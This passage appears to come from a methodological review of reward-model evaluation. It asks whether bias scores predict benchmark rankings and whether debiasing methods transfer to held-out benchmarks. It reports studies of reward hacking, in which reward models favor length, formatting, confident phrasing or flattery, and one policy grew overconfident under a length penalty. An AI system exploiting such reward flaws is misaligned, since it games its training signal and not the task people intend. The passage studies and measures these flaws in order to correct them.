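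Many of the labels did not match how the benchmarks correlated. Knowledge benchmarks correlated with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks within either group did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated weakly, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. The weak correlations may occur because concepts such as bias have several distinct parts, so Desai and colleagues don't treat them as proof of a bad benchmark.

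Agreement between benchmarks' model rankings often depended more on the method of measurement than on the concept measured. In tests of social bias, the gender and race versions of one benchmark ranked models more similarly than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. For a subset of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also estimated how much a shared scoring format and a shared concept each contributed to agreement, and found coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero (−0.058).

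BBQ, a common benchmark of social bias, is a good example of a mislabeled test. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher in absolute value (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A set of conflict pairs could be mislabeled in the same way.

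General ability probably explains some of the agreement between capability benchmarks, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it. They suggest removing the main shared pattern from all the scores before comparing them.

The remedy for a bias battery is to use different prompts and rewriters from the benchmark, and to report overlapping hypotheses separately. If only the length and formatting tests predict Hard accuracy, the study has shown that two measures of style bias agree. It would be more surprising and more useful if tests of flattery and confidence also predicted Hard accuracy.

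RM-Bench can also be used to check discriminant validity, meaning whether the score measures style bias specifically. A score for favoring long, formatted responses should predict the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy much better than it predicts Normal accuracy, where both responses have the same style. If it predicts both equally well, it is probably measuring something broader than style bias.

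### When the target shapes the battery

Suppose a researcher calculates the correlation, finds it disappointing, drops two hypotheses from the battery and tries again. Each change may be justified, but the researcher is now using the RM-Bench results to choose what goes into the battery. With 10 reward models, the best of 20 independent scores with no predictive value would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the ranking on average. Versions of one battery are related, so picking the best of them would still inflate the correlation, but by less.

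Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest and got a median error of 3.9 points. They say this figure does not estimate how well those five would work on new data, because they chose the five using the same scores that they then predicted. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median further.

Their test on newly released models was stricter. They chose the release period and the minimum number of known scores before looking at any errors, which gave them 27 models, and they predicted each model's scores using only models released earlier. The median error was 4.8 points with five known scores and 2.6 with ten, but they again counted each known score as an error of zero. For a model with 21 scores, ten zeros would make the median equal to the smallest of the 11 real errors, so much of the improvement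 may come from including the known scores.

A researcher who wants to improve a battery using RM-Bench results can split the reward models in half by family, revise the battery on one half, and test the final version once on the other. Alternatively, the researcher can test the revised battery on a benchmark that played no part in the revision.

Cleaner pairs don't guarantee better predictions either. Gevers and Daelemans compared the four commonsense benchmarks with revised versions that other researchers had filtered or paraphrased to remove known flaws. Overall, the revised versions were no better at predicting the other tasks. In the clearest case, the paraphrased version of WinoGrande correlated at only 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. A revised bias battery therefore needs its own test of predictive validity, even if every change improved its pairs.

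## Do bias scores and benchmark rankings agree across reward models?

No published study appears to have given several reward models a set of bias tests and correlated the results with their RM-Bench rankings. The available evidence is indirect. One study compares social bias with scores on the older RewardBench, and several others report scores for some of the same models, allowing rough comparisons. Some bias scores agree with benchmark rankings, but the agreement depends heavily on which models are compared.

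### Social bias in 24 models

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, come closest to a direct test. They measured social bias in 27 models, 24 of which had published RewardBench scores, ranging from 47.8 to 95.0. Of these 24, 13 are dedicated reward models and 11 are DPO models, which the researchers scored by their implicit rewards.

The main bias test uses StereoSet, a dataset of short contexts, each with three possible continuations. In an invented example, the context is "The girl got home from school." A stereotypical continuation is "She played with her dolls," an anti-stereotypical one is "She practiced her wrestling moves," and an unrelated one is "The bridge closes on Sundays." Pairing the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations gave 2,123 controlled pairs about race, profession, gender and religion.

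A model's bias score is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of pairs in which the model scores the anti-stereotypical continuation higher. Zero means no preference. A score of −0.56 means the model prefers the stereotypical continuation in 64% of pairs.

The study also includes pairs with a right answer, which test safety, everyday morality and ethical reasoning. These are the rank correlations with RewardBench scores:

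| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding stereotypes, all types together | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the overall bias score correlates fairly strongly with RewardBench rank, at 0.74. The seven models with the highest RewardBench scores were also the only ones that significantly preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation for race. But with so few models the correlation is uncertain, and Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.32 to 0.92.

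Adding the DPO models lowers the overall correlation to 0.14 and turns the gender correlation negative. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the negative trend to the type of model. The DPO models had little preference either way on gender, while the dedicated reward models preferred gender stereotypes regardless of rank. A researcher who didn't separate the two types could have concluded that better reward models are more sexist.

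Much of the correlation for race and religion also comes from differences between model families. Ghazaryan and Dönmez subtracted each base-model family's average from its members' scores, leaving only the differences within families. Across the 24 models, the correlations fell to −0.06 for race and −0.01 for religion. Removing the four models built on Llama 3 lowered the original correlations to 0.34 for race and 0.39 for religion, and neither remained significant.

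So a high RewardBench score mostly indicated that a model came from a family that avoids racial and religious stereotypes. It gave almost no information about which model in that family avoided them best. The families are small, so a modest relationship within them could have gone undetected.

### Two tests of gender bias that disagree

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also measured gender bias with WinoGender, a dataset of sentences about people in various occupations that differ only in whether the pronoun is male, female or neutral. Across the 24 models, the size of a model's preference for male or female pronouns had a correlation of −0.09 with its RewardBench score. The interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.33, so the data don't rule out a moderate relationship.

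The two gender tests also rank the models differently. Across 16 dedicated reward models, the sizes of the biases on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.38, which isn't statistically significant. On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the reverse. On WinoGender, six favored male pronouns, four favored female pronouns and six had no clear preference.

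ArmoRM is the clearest example of a model whose measured gender bias depends on the test. Of the five models studied in detail, it had the smallest gender bias on WinoGender but the largest on StereoSet, where it chose the stereotype in about two-thirds of the gender pairs. The tests measure different things. A model can score "he" and "she" equally in sentences about mechanics and still favor sentences in which girls play with dolls. A claim that "gender bias" predicts a benchmark ranking would therefore depend on which test the researcher had picked.

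Bias scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. InternLM2-7B was the only one of the five models that clearly favored anti-stereotypical continuations overall, choosing them in 59% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, that share fell to about 45%.

Another problem with the original result was that InternLM2-7B preferred an unrelated sentence to a stereotypical continuation in 56% of pairs, although the unrelated sentence made no sense in context. The other four models preferred the coherent continuation in 87% to 95% of pairs. With the explicit instruction, InternLM2-7B chose the unrelated sentence in only about 13% of pairs.

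This trade-off appeared across the 16 dedicated reward models, where those that avoided stereotypes more strongly had a weaker preference for the coherent continuation (correlation 0.63). A ranking by stereotype avoidance alone would therefore put some models near the top partly because they give less weight to context. In best-of-N sampling, such a model might reject relevant responses, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test this.

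Even the tests with right answers produced unstable rankings. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score of the five reward models but did not come first in safety, morality or ethics. On one set of moral judgments, its accuracy was 39.4% with the original prompt and 99.6% with a prompt that stated the task. Changing one line of the prompt could therefore reverse a test battery's ranking.

The study is limited as evidence about RM-Bench because it measures stereotypes rather than the length, formatting and confidence biases that most batteries test, and because it uses RewardBench, which barely separates the strongest models. Still, it has the largest panel of reward models available, and it checks for effects of model type and family that a simple correlation would miss.

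### Matching JudgeBiasBench with RM-Bench

JudgeBiasBench, the set of bias tests in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, covers biases closer to those in RM-Bench. It tests seven scalar reward models, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports RM-Bench Hard scores for three of them. Malik and colleagues report further scores for the AllenAI models. The bias score here is the Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of correct choices that become wrong.

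| Reward model | Bias Sensitivity Rate | RM-Bench Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama | 11.4% | 86.5% | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen | 11.4% | 70.1% | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-v0.2-Llama | 20.6% | 49.3% | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| AllenAI-Instruct | 23.3% | No match | 70.1% (probable) | 72.8% |
| AllenAI-Tulu | 25.0% | No match | 69.1% (probable) | 68.7% |
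| AllenAI-Base | 26.6% | No match | No match | 64.9% |

The two "probable" scores are for unnamed models in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues. These models' base models, training data and RewardBench 2 scores match those of the released AllenAI models. The seventh model, GRM, has no matching score in either study's main results.

None of these papers reports a correlation between JudgeBiasBench and the other benchmarks, so the coefficients below are new calculations from their published scores. A positive coefficient means less biased models rank higher.

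The relationship between bias scores and Hard accuracy can't be usefully estimated, because only three models have both scores, two of them have the same bias score, and all three come from one developer. The two less biased models have higher Hard accuracy than the third, but this is weak evidence that the two measures agree.

Across the five models, the correlation for the overall RM-Bench score is 0.67, with an interval from about −0.52 to 0.98. This correlation is even less reliable because one of the scores is doubtful. Skywork-v0.2-Llama scored 70.5% on Easy pairs and 74.2% on Normal pairs, while every other model in the same table scored higher on Easy pairs than on Normal ones. The previous version scored 89.0% on Easy pairs in the original RM-Bench study. If the newer version had matched that, its overall score would be 70.8% and the correlation would be about 0.97.

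RewardBench 2 gives a slightly better test because six models appear in both it and JudgeBiasBench. It is also a held-out benchmark, since JudgeBiasBench uses a different dataset. The correlation between bias scores and RewardBench 2 is 0.93, and a random order would agree at least this well about 1% of the time. Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench's plain pairs has a lower correlation with RewardBench 2, about 0.70.

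This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Five of the six models descend from Llama-3.1-8B, and two developers made all of them. Much of the correlation comes from the gap between the two Skywork-V2 models and the rest, and that gap could reflect the Skywork-V2 models' much larger training set. Bias scores and benchmark rankings also put the three AllenAI models in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

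The correlation also depends on which tests go into the bias score. It falls to 0.77 when the score averages only the seven tests of superficial features and leaves out the doubtful tests of gender and race. Both sets of scores were already public, so this comparison was not a forecast. The correlation of 0.93 is a good reason to run a proper study, which is still needed because this comparison covers only six related models.

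The sycophancy test by Fein and colleagues offers even less to compare, because only three of the five reward models it covers have Hard scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and all three were trained with the same method.

Agreement among the three benchmarks in *BiasReducer* would be only weak evidence of predictive validity, because the benchmarks are so similar. The paper treats RM-Bench Hard and JudgeBiasBench as tests of the same general problem, a preference for responses with superficial advantages. The third benchmark, Arena-StyleConflict, contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred a response over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

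### More biased, but higher on RM-Bench

The researchers behind JudgeBiasBench also ran it and RM-Bench on models they had trained themselves. This removes the problem of combining scores from different papers. They trained six scalar reward models, using two base models and three training methods. Each cell gives the Bias Sensitivity Rate, then the overall RM-Bench score:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
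|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | 33.3%, 69.8% | 31.2%, 67.3% |
| Ordinary pairs plus OffsetBias | 29.6%, 69.6% | 27.7%, 67.0% |
| Pairs aimed at specific biases | 12.2%, 71.3% | 9.3%, 70.1% |

Across the six reward models, the correlation between low bias and a high RM-Bench score is 0.43. In all three rows, however, the Qwen model is more biased and also scores higher on RM-Bench, so predicting the higher scorer from bias alone would be wrong each time.

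This is probably because the base models differ in other skills. Malik and colleagues started from related Qwen and Llama models and trained reward models on the same combined data. The Qwen version scored 71.6% on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 61.7% for the Llama version. Mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench score, so a small advantage there can outweigh a small difference in bias. The gaps in the table are only 1 to 3 points, and each combination appears once, so new training runs might give a different result.

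For generative judges, the same researchers published bias and RM-Bench scores for four language models that they had not trained further. The least biased, Qwen3-8B, also had the highest RM-Bench score, and the rank correlation across the four is 0.8. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least this high one time in six.

The two measurements also overlap, because a judge that is sensitive to the order of the responses loses points on both. The battery tests whether a judge changes its choice when the worse response comes first, and the RM-Bench score counts a choice as correct only if the judge makes it in both orders.

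### How high is the bar?

Ordinary benchmarks can predict each other very well without measuring any named bias. Malik and colleagues compared five benchmark scores for the 17 reward models in their PPO experiments. Two of the scores come from the human-vote and correctness parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). These are the published Pearson correlations:

| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE votes | PPE correctness |
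|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | | | |
| PPE votes | 0.89 | 0.94 | | |
| PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | |
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.96 in this panel, so RewardBench 2 accounts for 92% of the variation in RM-Bench scores (0.96² ≈ 0.92). A bias battery can therefore add little to a prediction of RM-Bench scores that already uses RewardBench 2. For example, a bias score that had a correlation of 0.8 with each benchmark would look like an excellent predictor of RM-Bench by itself, but adding it to the prediction would raise the explained variation only from 92.2% to 92.4%.

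The high correlations owe a lot to the three weak models in the panel, which score far below the rest on nearly every benchmark. Recalculating RM-Bench's correlations without them gives much lower figures:

| RM-Bench compared with | All 17 models | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| RewardBench | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| PPE votes | 0.94 | 0.53 |

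With a correlation of 0.78, the same hypothetical bias score would be much more useful, raising the explained variation from 61% to 69%. Including broken models in the panel therefore makes every benchmark look like a good predictor and hides what a bias score could add. Few developers need help avoiding a reward model that scores 33% on RM-Bench, so the lower figures are more relevant.

Malik and colleagues trained all 17 models themselves, with similar methods and data. They also found that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench.

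### A different panel, the opposite result

*Skywork-Reward-V2* has scores for a more varied panel. Its main results include eight older open reward models from several developers and eight new models that share one training method. The following rank correlations between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench use those scores:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench Hard |
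|---|---|---|---|
| Older open models | 8 | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| Skywork-V2 series | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both groups together | 16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

All eight models in the Skywork-V2 series rank in the same order on the two benchmarks. They differ mainly in size, base model and, for one of them, extra training data, so a better model tends to be better at everything. A bias score would add the least information for a group of models like this.

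Among the older models, those with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to have lower Hard accuracy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scored 75.3% on RewardBench 2 but had the lowest Hard accuracy of the eight, at 42.1%. InternLM2-20B-reward scored 56.3% on RewardBench 2 and had the highest Hard accuracy, at 62.8%. The correlation is almost the same for the original RewardBench, at −0.71.

Style bias is a plausible explanation. The older models with the highest RewardBench scores also tended to have the largest gaps between Easy and Hard accuracy. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 92.4% on Easy pairs and 45.5% on Hard ones. If its training data rewarded rich style along with good content, the model could do well on ordinary benchmarks but fail when the worse response had the richer style.

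With only eight models, the confidence interval for the −0.74 correlation runs from about −0.95 to −0.07. The models also aren't independent, since two come from Skywork and, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez note, INF-ORM-70B was trained on data derived from Skywork's. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect one popular dataset. It may also be out of date, because the Skywork-V2 series scores high on RewardBench 2 and has much better Hard accuracy. Its strongest version, which was trained on extra pairs with corrected labels, reached 93.5%.

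Even so, a bias battery is most promising for the older models. General benchmarks predicted Hard accuracy in the wrong direction for these models, so a battery that correctly identified style bias could have greatly improved the forecast. We can't tell from the published scores whether it would have, because JudgeBiasBench includes only one of the eight models, Skywork-v0.2-Llama. Running the battery on the other seven would be an easy and informative test.

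### Ranking models by their disagreements

The choice of responses can affect a ranking as much as the choice of models. When two reward models agree on most response pairs, only the pairs they disagree on can separate them, and an ordinary benchmark may contain few of those.

Suppose models A and B agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs. On the other 100, A is right 60 times and B is right 40 times. Their accuracy differs by 2 points on the full set but by 20 points on the disagreements. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain only about 10 disagreements, so B could easily score higher by chance.

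*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes a procedure that looks for the disagreements directly:

1. Several language models answer each prompt, and every reward model scores all the answers.
2. For each prompt, the procedure rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every two reward models, it finds the pairs of answers on which their rescaled scores disagree most.
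4. An oracle, meaning a judge whose verdicts count as correct, settles the disagreements, and the procedure records which reward model wins.

The paper also ranks the reward models in five runs using random samples, which shows how much their ranks vary with the sample.

This method should separate similar models with fewer verdicts, but the resulting ranking measures something different from average accuracy. A reward model could lose many of these contests because of a few extreme mistakes and still be right more often on ordinary responses. The rescaling can also make trivial differences look like strong preferences. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt between 2.00 and 2.01, the rescaled scores still run from 0 to 1. And if the oracle is a language model that favors long answers, reward models with the same bias will tend to win.

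The method is attractive for predicting rankings from bias scores because two strong reward models are likely to agree when one answer is plainly wrong. Their largest disagreements may well involve a feature that one of them scores too highly, such as confident phrasing or a long list. If so, a set of bias tests should predict the winners of these contests better than it predicts the RM-Bench average, where mathematics and code count for half the score.

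## Does removing a measured bias raise scores on held-out benchmarks?

Removing a measured bias raises a reward model's scores most on benchmarks that penalize that same bias. On other benchmarks, the gains are smaller, and some scores fall. A correction can also look successful on a fixed set of responses, then fail when a developer uses the reward model to select among new responses or to train a policy.

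### Changing one model instead of comparing many

Two reward models with different bias scores usually also differ in base model, size or training data. If a researcher reduces the bias of a single model and its benchmark score rises, none of those differences can explain the gain.

JudgeBiasBench trained six models, using Qwen and Llama as base models. For each base model, training on pairs aimed at specific biases lowered the bias and raised the overall RM-Bench score, by 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.8 for Llama. However, the Qwen versions scored higher on RM-Bench than the Llama versions even though they were more biased.

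If a reward model scores higher on a benchmark after training to reduce a bias, that doesn't prove the lower bias caused the gain. The new training pairs also give the model more training in telling good answers from bad ones, so a fair comparison needs a version trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The benchmark also has to be held out and test more than the bias the researcher removed.

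### Why Hard accuracy rises almost automatically

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to whichever response has the richer style. Without that bonus, the correct response's score minus the wrong one's is 4, 3, 1, 1 and −1 on five prompts. On Normal pairs the bonus cancels out, so the model gets four of the five right. On Hard pairs the wrong response gets the bonus, so the differences fall to 2, 1, −1, −1 and −3, and the model gets only two right.

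Removing the bonus, or turning it into a penalty, changes the accuracies as follows:

| Effect of richer style on the score | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 73% |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| −2 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The model judges content equally well in all three rows. Removing its style bias doubles its Hard accuracy but raises the average by less than 7 points. The last version has the highest Hard accuracy, even though it is as biased against rich style as the first was in favor of it.

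A study that corrects length or formatting bias therefore needs to report Easy and Normal accuracy too. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the correction removed the bias or reversed it, or whether the model got better at recognizing correct content.

### Changing the weight of each training pair

*Patterning in Practice* reports all three levels. The researchers trained a scalar reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs from Skywork v0.2. They estimated how each pair contributed to the model's style bias, gave every pair a new weight and trained the model again.

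The weights come from a quantity called susceptibility. A sampling program makes many small random changes to the trained model's parameters, favoring versions that still fit the training data. For each version it records the loss on individual training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs of RM-Bench. If versions with a low loss on some training pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard pairs, then giving that training pair more weight should help with Hard pairs. In symbols, the susceptibility is

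χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the loss on one level of RM-Bench, ℓ is the loss on the training pair and L is the average training loss. A negative χ means that more weight on the pair should lower φ.

The researchers then set target changes for the three losses in the proportions +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. They calculated the smallest change in the weights that should move the losses in these proportions, and tuned its overall strength by trial. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, so the researchers swapped their chosen and rejected labels. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of question at each level, 15 in all.

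These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| New weights, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| New weights, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy also fell slightly, so the model became less biased toward rich style without getting better at recognizing correct answers. With 15 targets, the overall RM-Bench score rose by 1.7 points, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3.

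Neither benchmark was held out, because the researchers used RM-Bench losses to define the targets and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and the strength of the reweighting. The gain on Hard shows that the method can steer a reward model toward a stated target, but the losses on RewardBench 2 are evidence against wider transfer.

The averages also combine very different results across domains. In chat, the three-target version moved Hard accuracy from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy from 90.5% to 65.5%. The two are now almost equal, but both are below the Normal accuracy of 74.3%. Style may still affect the model's choices, favoring the richer response on some prompts and the plainer one on others. In code, Hard accuracy barely changed (29.1% to 29.4%).

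The worst side effect was a drop in Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests, where the wrong response is a refusal. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Their method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter of them had negative weights. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the drop in Easy accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3, without reducing the overall gain on Hard pairs. Much of the harm could therefore be avoided while still reducing the style bias.

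The three-target weights also raised Hard accuracy on models the researchers had not computed them for. Accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The correction transferred much better between sizes of Gemma than to another model family, but even the Gemma gains were on the same benchmark, and RewardBench 2 scores fell for all three models.

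### Editing the final layer

*BiasReducer* edits the final layer of a trained scalar reward model without changing the training data. Like the probe correction by Fein and colleagues, it removes a direction from that layer, but it also selects which biases to correct on each new dataset.

The method has three stages:

1. It trains a small network on the reward model's internal representations, so that seven of the network's outputs track length, verbosity, formatting, emoji use, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Measurements of the text and controlled rewrites show the network what each output should represent.
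2. For each feature a, it finds the direction C in the reward model's representation that varies with the feature. It then replaces the final layer's weights w with w − λ((w·C)/(C·C))C. The strength λ is the one that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit.
3. On a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. One version applies only the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four.

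The researchers tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the same models with RRM, a method that builds extra preference pairs from existing training data. The average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Original | RRM fine-tuning | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
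| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

All five models improved on all three benchmarks, though RRM did better than the edits for two of the models on JudgeBiasBench. The Hard accuracies aren't directly comparable with those in other studies, because the published averages weight the domains by number of prompts. With RM-Bench's usual equal weights, the average would rise from 46.0% to 56.6%.

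The largest gain, 18 points, was on Arena-StyleConflict, which contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. A program that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The researchers excluded pairs in which people preferred the longer response, where a weaker preference for length could lower accuracy. The gain therefore shows that the edits reduced the models' dependence on style, but not that the models now agree with people more often overall.

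RM-Bench Hard has the same limitation, and the main results don't include Easy or Normal accuracy. Average Hard accuracy rose in every domain, by 18.7 points in chat, 11.3 in code, 7.1 in mathematics and 5.1 in safety. InternLM2-7B, the strongest of the five models in mathematics, lost about a point in that domain. A smaller style bias could produce all of these changes without any improvement in the models' knowledge of code or mathematics.

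The method also has access to the benchmark's responses, though not their labels, before it selects the edits. For JudgeBiasBench, it selects edits separately for each of seven bias tests, so it benefits from data already sorted by bias, which developers rarely have.

In one comparison, the researchers avoided this problem by taking the single edit that worked best on ordinary training data and applying it unchanged to all three benchmarks. It raised average accuracy by 6.6 points on RM-Bench Hard, 10.1 on Arena-StyleConflict and 1.0 on JudgeBiasBench. Choosing a single edit to suit RM-Bench Hard raised accuracy there by 6.2 points, which was no better than the fixed edit. On JudgeBiasBench, most of the gain depended on fitting the edits to each test.

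### Training against discovered biases

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for unknown biases with new training data. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. A second language model checks an explanation by adding the described behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. It then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

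Training on these checks helped, but the explanations remained unreliable. For the reward model FsfairX, an explainer built on Qwen3-4B passed in both directions 32.3% of the time before the training and 48.4% afterward.

Applied to 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the process found six suspicious patterns:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- using polished, prestigious language
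- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope beyond the question
- sounding more decisive than the evidence allows
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

As in Bharadwaj et al.'s fine-tuning, GPT-4o then added the unwanted features to rejected responses and left the chosen ones unchanged. He et al. fine-tuned three reward models on the resulting pairs. As a control, which many debiasing studies lack, they also trained each model separately on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

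RewardHackBench tests five kinds of reward hacking, and JudgeBench tests general judging ability. Each cell gives the accuracy of the original model, then after training on ordinary data, then after training on targeted data:

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2%, 74.8%, 77.8% | 62.6%, 65.1%, 70.4% | 58.6%, 59.4%, 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2%, 76.2%, 78.7% | 69.0%, 70.1%, 74.5% | 63.5%, 61.6%, 62.2% |
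| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9%, 77.6%, 78.0% | 75.8%, 76.4%, 76.6% | 70.7%, 71.5%, 70.3% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without that control, the targeted data would have looked more than twice as effective as it was. For the Skywork model, the difference between the two kinds of data was about 4 cases out of 967.

The extra gain on JudgeBiasBench is larger for the other two models, at 5.3 and 4.4 points, but the benchmark overlaps with the training. The padding in the training data resembles the benchmark's length test, and the decisive wording resembles its assertiveness test. In both the training data and the benchmark, a language model adds the feature to the worse response.

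RewardHackBench's test of broken reasoning gives better evidence of transfer because it doesn't correspond to any of the six patterns. The targeted data raised accuracy on this test more than ordinary data did, by 4.3 points for FsfairX and 5.0 points for RM-Mistral-7B. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 140 cases, which would make these differences only six and seven cases. The Skywork model didn't improve with either kind of data.

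General ability, as measured by JudgeBench, barely changed from the original models. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork. The study therefore offers some evidence that removing these biases helps with other kinds of reward hacking, but almost none that it makes a reward model a better judge in general.

### Training on what should matter

Crome, the training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), uses a language model to list the qualities that a good answer to a prompt should have, such as accuracy or clarity, and then to improve or degrade an answer in one quality at a time. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. Crome also matches pairs of answers with a question that neither answer addresses and labels each pair a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences that are irrelevant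 to the question.

Crome doesn't require anyone to name length, formatting or any other unwanted feature in advance. Compared with ordinary training, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to about 5 percentage points. It also made reward models more accurate on reWordBench, the set of paraphrases, typing errors and other changes described earlier. Crome's training wasn't built around those changes, so the gain on reWordBench is better evidence of transfer than a higher Hard score after a length correction. But reWordBench mostly tests stability, so the gain doesn't show whether Crome reduces a preference for longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* notes that the Crome study didn't include RM-Bench.

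### A correction that works only on average

The main evidence against relying on benchmark gains comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who re-evaluated a published length correction. The correction fits a smooth curve to a reward model's scores across responses of different lengths, then subtracts the curve. They applied it to five reward models and used each for best-of-N sampling.

On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four leading reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

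An invented example shows how this can happen, with a straight line in place of the curve:

| Response | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Prompt A, longer | 100 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 300 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Prompt B, longer | 350 | 3 | 0.31 |

The original model has no length bias within either prompt, but prompt B has longer responses and higher scores, so length and score are strongly correlated across all four responses. Subtracting the best-fitting line removes this correlation, but it also creates a preference for the shorter response to each prompt.

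After the correction, all five models favored longer responses to the same prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the four leading models, this preference was stronger than before. The same method therefore left opposite length biases on the two datasets.

The correction had a mixed effect on the quality of the selected responses. On AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model. The correction's failure to remove length bias was more consistent than its harm to the results. The probe correction by Fein and colleagues did better in the same re-evaluation and still improved the outcome for four of the five reward models.

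### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also found that discouraging one bias during training could strengthen another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using Skywork-V2-Llama as the reward model. The reward was

R − λn/100,

where R is the reward model's score, n is the number of tokens in the response and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 8, each extra 100 tokens costs 8 points. They ran the training four times at each of three settings (0, 4 and 8). The averages at the two extremes were:

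| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
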